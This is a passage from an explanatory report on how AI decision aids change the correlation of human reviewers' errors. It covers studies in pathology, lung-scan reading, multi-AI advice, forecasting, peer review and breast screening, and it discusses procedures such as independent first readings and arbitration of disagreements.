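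Those five readings are the best evidence that the AI did harm. Total misses still fell by 19, so AI help must have turned at least 24 missed cancers into correct diagnoses. Decisions improved on average, but a second pathologist using the same software would be a weak safeguard on slides like those six.

The AI had correctly diagnosed most of the other missed cancers with high confidence, but the pathologists had called them high-grade dysplasia. Nearly half of the misses therefore came from rejecting correct advice, so telling pathologists to trust the AI less could have made things worse.

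### When a model makes mistakes less alike

People who work without a model can also share errors, because the same cases mislead them. If a model helps with those cases, people's remaining mistakes can overlap less. *Tool and tutor?* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) found this in two experiments with 576 medical trainees at a Chinese hospital who were new to reading lung scans.

In the first experiment, 336 trainees attended a workshop on ten example cases and then judged whether 30 new scans showed cancer. Half of the scans showed cancer, and the AI judged 25 of the 30 correctly. Some trainees had AI help in the workshop, some during the 30 diagnoses, some in both and some in neither.

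The researchers measured shared errors in two ways. A trainee's common-error score is the average number of others in the same group who made each of that trainee's mistakes. If someone misreads two scans, which five and six others also misread, the score is 5.5. The dependence penalty is the accuracy that shared errors cost a panel of three:

dependence penalty = majority's accuracy if errors were independent − majority's actual accuracy.

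They calculated it for every possible panel of three within each group.

| AI help | Individual accuracy | Majority if errors were independent | Actual majority | Dependence penalty | Common-error score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 67.8% | 75.6% | 70.5% | 5.1 points | 47.1 |
| Workshop only | 71.0% | 79.7% | 73.3% | 6.4 points | 41.3 |
| Diagnosis only | 75.5% | 84.9% | 82.6% | 2.3 points | 25.7 |
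| Both | 81.3% | 90.8% | 88.8% | 2.0 points | 21.2 |

A common-error score falls whenever people make fewer mistakes, so it should be compared with the score expected if mistakes were spread randomly over the scans. For unaided trainees, each mistake would then have been shared by about 27 others, but the actual figure was 47. For trainees who had AI during diagnosis, the expected figure was about 20 and the actual figure was 26. Their mistakes were therefore less alike than those of the unaided trainees, as well as fewer.

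Panels of unaided trainees called 41.5% of the harmless scans cancerous, and AI help during diagnosis cut this to 13.2%. The trainees with AI help didn't copy it blindly. When the AI was wrong about a scan, they were right 67% of the time, almost the same as the unaided group's accuracy on all 30 scans.

Panels with AI only during diagnosis were more accurate than unaided panels but missed more cancers (21.6% compared with 17.5%). With equal numbers of cancerous and harmless scans, the AI made these panels' decisions worse if missing a cancer is more than about seven times as bad as a false alarm. Panels with AI in both stages missed only 9.1% of cancers.

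Workshop help alone increased the penalty slightly, by 1.3 points, perhaps because everyone learned the same lessons from the same annotated examples. The reported significance tests are not convincing, since they compare thousands of simulated panels drawn from the same 84 people per group and the same 30 scans. Panels with only workshop help were still more accurate than unaided ones.

The second experiment suggests that the benefit can last after the AI is removed. Trainees who had the AI for their first 15 scans and then lost it judged 87.7% of the next 15 correctly, compared with 77.8% for trainees who never had it. The dependence penalty was 2.6 points in the first group and 5.2 in the second. All participants were novices competing for prizes, so the results may not apply to experienced staff on a routine shift.

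### Advice from several models

Consulting more than one model may seem to restore diversity. Tsuchiya and Baba (2026), in *More Isn't Always Better*, gave 260 online workers in Japan advice from one, three or five AIs. Participants judged 50 cases from one of three sets: whether a person earned over $50,000, whether a defendant would reoffend, or whether someone on a speed date would want to meet again. Each AI was a decision tree that was right on exactly 35 of the 50 cases, and GPT-4o wrote its explanations.

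People made better decisions with advice from three AIs than from one on the income task (73.7% against 70.6%) and the dating task, but not detectably better ones on the reoffending task. Advice from five AIs did not lead to significantly better decisions than advice from one on any task.

Participants answered before and after seeing the advice, so the researchers could tell when people gave up a correct answer. The table covers cases where a participant's first answer disagreed with the majority of a three-AI panel.

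| Task | Kept a right answer when all three AIs were wrong | Kept a right answer when two were wrong | Switched to the right answer when all three AIs were right | Switched when two were right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Income | 21% | 60% | 90% | 46% |
| Reoffending | 42% | 75% | 54% | 31% |
| Dating | 32% | 65% | 59% | 37% |

A single dissenting AI made people much more likely to keep a correct answer, but it also made them less likely to accept a correction. Whether people gave unanimity too much weight depends on how similar the AIs were. A unanimous panel would be right 93% of the time if the three trees made independent mistakes, and 70% of the time if they were copies. The trees were trained on the same 500 cases, so the true figure is probably in between.

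Language models from different companies can also make similar mistakes. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, asked older versions of GPT, Claude and Gemini to estimate probabilities for 568 questions from Metaculus, a forecasting website, whose answers were already known. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.77. By the standard formula for averaging correlated forecasts, three such models are worth

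3 ÷ (1 + 2 × 0.77) = 1.2 independent ones.

That correlation probably overstates how much the models' biases overlap. Spiro defines an error as the forecast minus the outcome, which is 0 or 1. Two forecasters who say 50% to everything therefore have perfectly correlated errors, because their errors vary only with the outcomes, which are the same for both. Spiro says human forecasters' errors typically correlate at 0.1 to 0.3, but the comparison with models is hard to interpret for the same reason.

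### How much of a model's bias do people absorb?

Spiro also tested whether human forecasts had moved towards the models' forecasts after ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. On 179 questions that were open before and after the launch, the Metaculus community's forecasts shifted towards the models'. But they also shifted towards the true outcomes, and after controlling for that, Spiro detected no separate influence from the models.

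This is mildly reassuring at best. The study had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect as small as the one it estimated. It also compared each question's last forecast before November 2022 with its first one after 1 February 2023, when ChatGPT had been available for only about two months. Metaculus forecasters were far more accurate than the models, so they had little reason to defer to them. Spiro found some sign that the models had learned their biases from people. Before ChatGPT, humans and models tended to overestimate the same kinds of events, though this comparison covers only five categories.

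Studies in which people definitely saw the advice are more informative. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) tested a tool that helps people check whether a case meets the requirements for a default judgment, which a court can grant when a defendant doesn't respond. Reviewers caught most of the tool's mistakes. They followed some wrong recommendations on points that unaided reviewers got right, but the gains from correct recommendations outweighed those losses.

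### The case for consistency

Consistency has value apart from accuracy. Two people in the same situation should get the same answer, and someone jailed because a strict judge was on duty instead of a lenient one has a fair complaint, even if either judge's decision would have been defensible. A rule that changes with the reviewer is also hard to plan around or challenge.

Consistent mistakes can be easier to correct than scattered ones. If software misclassifies one type of tumour, a hospital that notices can fix the software and trace the affected patients. There may be no pattern to notice when eight pathologists misjudge different tumours on different days.

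In admissions and similar work, no later outcome shows who should have been accepted, so inconsistency may be the only kind of error that an organisation can measure. For numerical estimates, reducing it can improve accuracy even when nobody can check the answers, because

mean squared error = bias² + noise²,

where bias is the average error and noise is the scatter between judgements. In the earlier example of three fraud analysts, moving halfway towards a score cut noise from 8 points to 4. If their estimates had no bias to begin with, squared error falls from 64 to 16 plus whatever bias the score introduces. They come out ahead unless that bias exceeds about 7 points.

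This is a good argument for a shared score when reviewers are noisy and the score is roughly right, but it is weaker when the score leaves out important facts. If two families have identical records but one home is unsafe, and only the caseworker's notes mention it, giving both families the same answer is unfair. A shared score's mistakes also fall on the same people each time. If a model mistakes an unusual but honest customer for a thief, that customer may have every purchase rejected.

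Copying also makes agreement weaker evidence that a decision is right. When two independent reviewers who are each right 80% of the time agree, they are right in 94% of cases (0.64 ÷ 0.68). When two reviewers agree because they both copy a model that is right 85% of the time, they are right in 85% of cases, and their agreement doesn't help identify which ones.

An organisation can make its decisions more consistent by pooling the judgements of independent reviewers. If each reviewer is right 80% of the time, two separate panels of three would reach the same decision in 81% of cases, compared with 68% for two individuals. But panels need three times as many reviews, so they are practical mainly for serious or doubtful cases.

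### Judging before seeing the score

If reviewers record an answer before they see the model's score, that answer stays independent of the score even if they later change their minds. The organisation can then combine it with the model's answer by a fixed rule. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) reports that aggregating human and AI judgements independently improves accuracy.

The reviewer's final answer is much less protected. Tsuchiya and Baba's participants all answered first, but still gave up most of their correct answers when three AIs agreed on a wrong one. *First Impressions* (2026), a study of AI summaries in online shopping, cites earlier research in which people relied too much on AI advice even when it conflicted with their own assessment and an expert's. The prostate radiologists had the opposite problem and hardly changed their scores.

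Answering twice also takes time, and reviewers can't use the score to decide where to look first. The Colorado child protection teams seem to have benefited from having a family's history summed up before they decided, and they might lose that benefit if the score came last.

### Showing the model to one reviewer

In the opening example, the most accurate panel was the one in which a single member copied the model. *Designing AI-Augmented Peer Review* (Gans, 2026), a working paper from the US National Bureau of Economic Research, makes a related argument about scientific journals. When an editor already has an AI report on a manuscript, human reviewers are useful for what they add to it. If both reviewers read the report, they may investigate the same issues, repeat its mistakes and overlook the problems it omits. Giving it to only one reviewer can combine AI help with an independent investigation.

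If one reviewer copies a model that is 85% accurate and another judges alone with 80% accuracy, they agree on 71% of yes-or-no cases and are right in 96% of those. The editor then knows that the other 29% need more attention. If both reviewers copy the model, the editor has no disagreements to investigate.

Direct evidence is scarce. *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026) includes a tiny feasibility study in which four people rated a conference submission using the same AI critique. They gave it 5, 5, 5 and 6, while the original reviewers had given it 3, 6, 6 and 8. The new ratings were closer together, but at least one of the four people also looked at the manuscript, and a single set of ratings can't show whether the narrower range was more accurate. In the study of *Nature* papers described earlier, Kim and colleagues found that 26% of the AI reviewers' criticisms had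 no similar counterpart in any human review. An AI report can therefore add new points, but the editor already gets them from the first reviewer who reads it.

The main difficulty is enforcement, because reviewers can consult an AI privately, and different tools may make similar errors. Gans argues that sharing an official report could help if it replaced some of that private use, though giving it to one reviewer might still be better than giving it to both or neither. Withholding the report until the reviews are submitted doesn't fully solve the problem, because reviewers who know what it will check may leave those issues to the AI. Journals would also have to monitor compliance and protect confidentiality. Gans proposes that journals randomly vary who gets the report and compare how much reviewers disagree, which would test the policies without needing to know a manuscript's true quality.

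### Showing the model's confidence

Reviewers could use a confidence score to decide when to rely on their own judgement. In the larynx study, the AI's confidence was low for all six cancers it missed, but the less experienced pathologists ignored this warning despite a video tutorial and a written guide. Two of them accepted the AI's diagnoses of low-grade dysplasia or no dysplasia. The specialists were also wrong about some of these slides, but less badly. One rejected the AI's diagnosis of low-grade dysplasia and chose high-grade, which is closer to cancer.

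Bellahsen-Harrar and colleagues suggest making low confidence more prominent, for example with a pop-up alert. The software could also hide its diagnosis when confidence is low. Hiding it would probably have reduced agreement only slightly, because kappa on the low-confidence slides was 0.52 without AI and 0.53 with it. On the high-confidence slides, kappa rose from 0.73 without AI to 0.81 with it.

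Reviewers can trust confidence scores too much. The AI misclassified three slides of high-grade dysplasia as cancer, two of them with high confidence. The pathologists corrected all three, but they might not have corrected those two under a rule to accept every confident diagnosis.

### Sending disagreements to another reviewer

*The hybrid confirmation tree* describes a procedure that uses a second person only when needed:

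1. One person and the model judge the case independently.
2. If they agree, their answer is final.
3. If they disagree, another person judges the case and the majority decides.

Suppose two people are each right 80% of the time and a model is right 85% of the time. If the second person decides only the cases where the first person and the model disagree, accuracy is 91.2%, the same as in a full vote among the three, and the second person reviews only 29% of cases. A panel of three people who are each right 80% of the time would need more than twice as many human reviews and would be right 89.6% of the time. As before, the calculation assumes independent mistakes.

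Breast screening offers the best evidence, because many services already have two people read every mammogram and an arbitrator settle disagreements. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* estimated that replacing one of the two original readers with AI would have raised cancer detection from 8.7 to 10.2 per 1,000 women at sites that arbitrate every decision to call a woman back, and from 8.5 to 10.2 at sites that arbitrate only disagreements.

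Human readings before arbitration fell by 46%, but arbitrations rose by 60%, from 7,740 to 12,408. Total reader time fell by 32%, and the published totals imply that each arbitration counts as five ordinary readings. A service with few qualified arbitrators might therefore struggle even with a lower total workload. The change also missed 40 cancers that two human readers had caught, 35 of them high-risk. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* warns that estimates from old readings may understate the number of arbitrations, and that real data on disagreements between AI and readers are scarce.

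*Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* describes a more cautious version in live use. Two people read each mammogram, with a third to settle disagreements, and none of them could see the AI's output. If they decided not to call a woman back but the AI had flagged her mammogram, two or three senior readers looked again with the AI's suspicious areas marked. This keeps the first readings independent but saves no labour. The extra review can find cancers that the first readers missed, but it can't remove their false alarms.

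None of these procedures catches a mistake that the person and the model both make, because a shared mistake produces no disagreement. In the invented example, both are wrong in 3% of cases if their errors are independent, and in more if they tend to err on the same cases. Checking a random sample of cases where they agree would reveal some of these errors but would require more reviews.

The size of a disagreement can also be a poor guide to where human effort is most useful. *When Should Humans Step In?* (Tan, Sagan and colleagues, 2026) splits peer review into ten aspects, such as novelty and clarity, and examines which ones a human should assess after a language model has scored them all. If the model always scores novelty two points higher than people do, the disagreement is large, but subtracting two points corrects it. If the model gives nearly every paper the same score for rigour,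 a human assessment of rigour adds much more.

In a study of up to 3,408 conference submissions, human assessments of three well-chosen aspects predicted a paper's average rating almost as well as assessments of all ten. Choosing aspects by how much people and the model disagreed did substantially worse. But a language model had extracted the human assessments from complete reviews, so the study doesn't show that a reviewer who looks at only three aspects would do as well. The reviewers' average rating, which was the prediction target, also measures agreement rather than a paper's true quality.

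### Learning from cases where experts agree

An organisation can also use agreement to improve the model before anyone sees its scores. *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (De-Arteaga, Jeanselme and colleagues, 2021) does this for cases where the outcome in a model's training data, such as a child's removal from home, is a poor stand-in for what matters.

Their method works even if only one expert decided each past case. They train a model to predict the experts' decisions and look for cases where it is at least 95% certain. They then check that this certainty doesn't depend on the decisions of one or two experts. For the cases that pass, they replace the recorded outcome in the training data with the experts' usual decision, and they leave the other cases unchanged.

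The researchers tested this on 46,544 referrals to the Allegheny hotline from 2010 to 2014. The new model was better at identifying cases in which investigators later confirmed the allegations or the family was offered services, although it was not trained on either outcome. It predicted removal from home about as well as the previous model. These outcomes exist only for referrals that the agency investigated, so the test provides little evidence about the rest.

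The method assumes that experts who agree are right. In simulations with emergency patients, it raised the AUC from about 0.80 to 0.86 when the experts agreed mainly on cases they judged well. It still helped slightly when half of the experts turned away every woman. When all of them did, the AUC fell to 0.60 because the model learned their shared prejudice. De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest checking whether the new labels change how often the model selects people from different groups, but a change would only signal a possible problem, since the groups may differ in need.

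The Allegheny decisions also dated from before the county introduced a model. If reviewers had been copying a model's scores, their agreement would partly reflect that model's mistakes, and training on that agreement would pass the mistakes on to the next model. An organisation that wants to use this method later therefore needs to keep some decisions that reviewers made without seeing a score.
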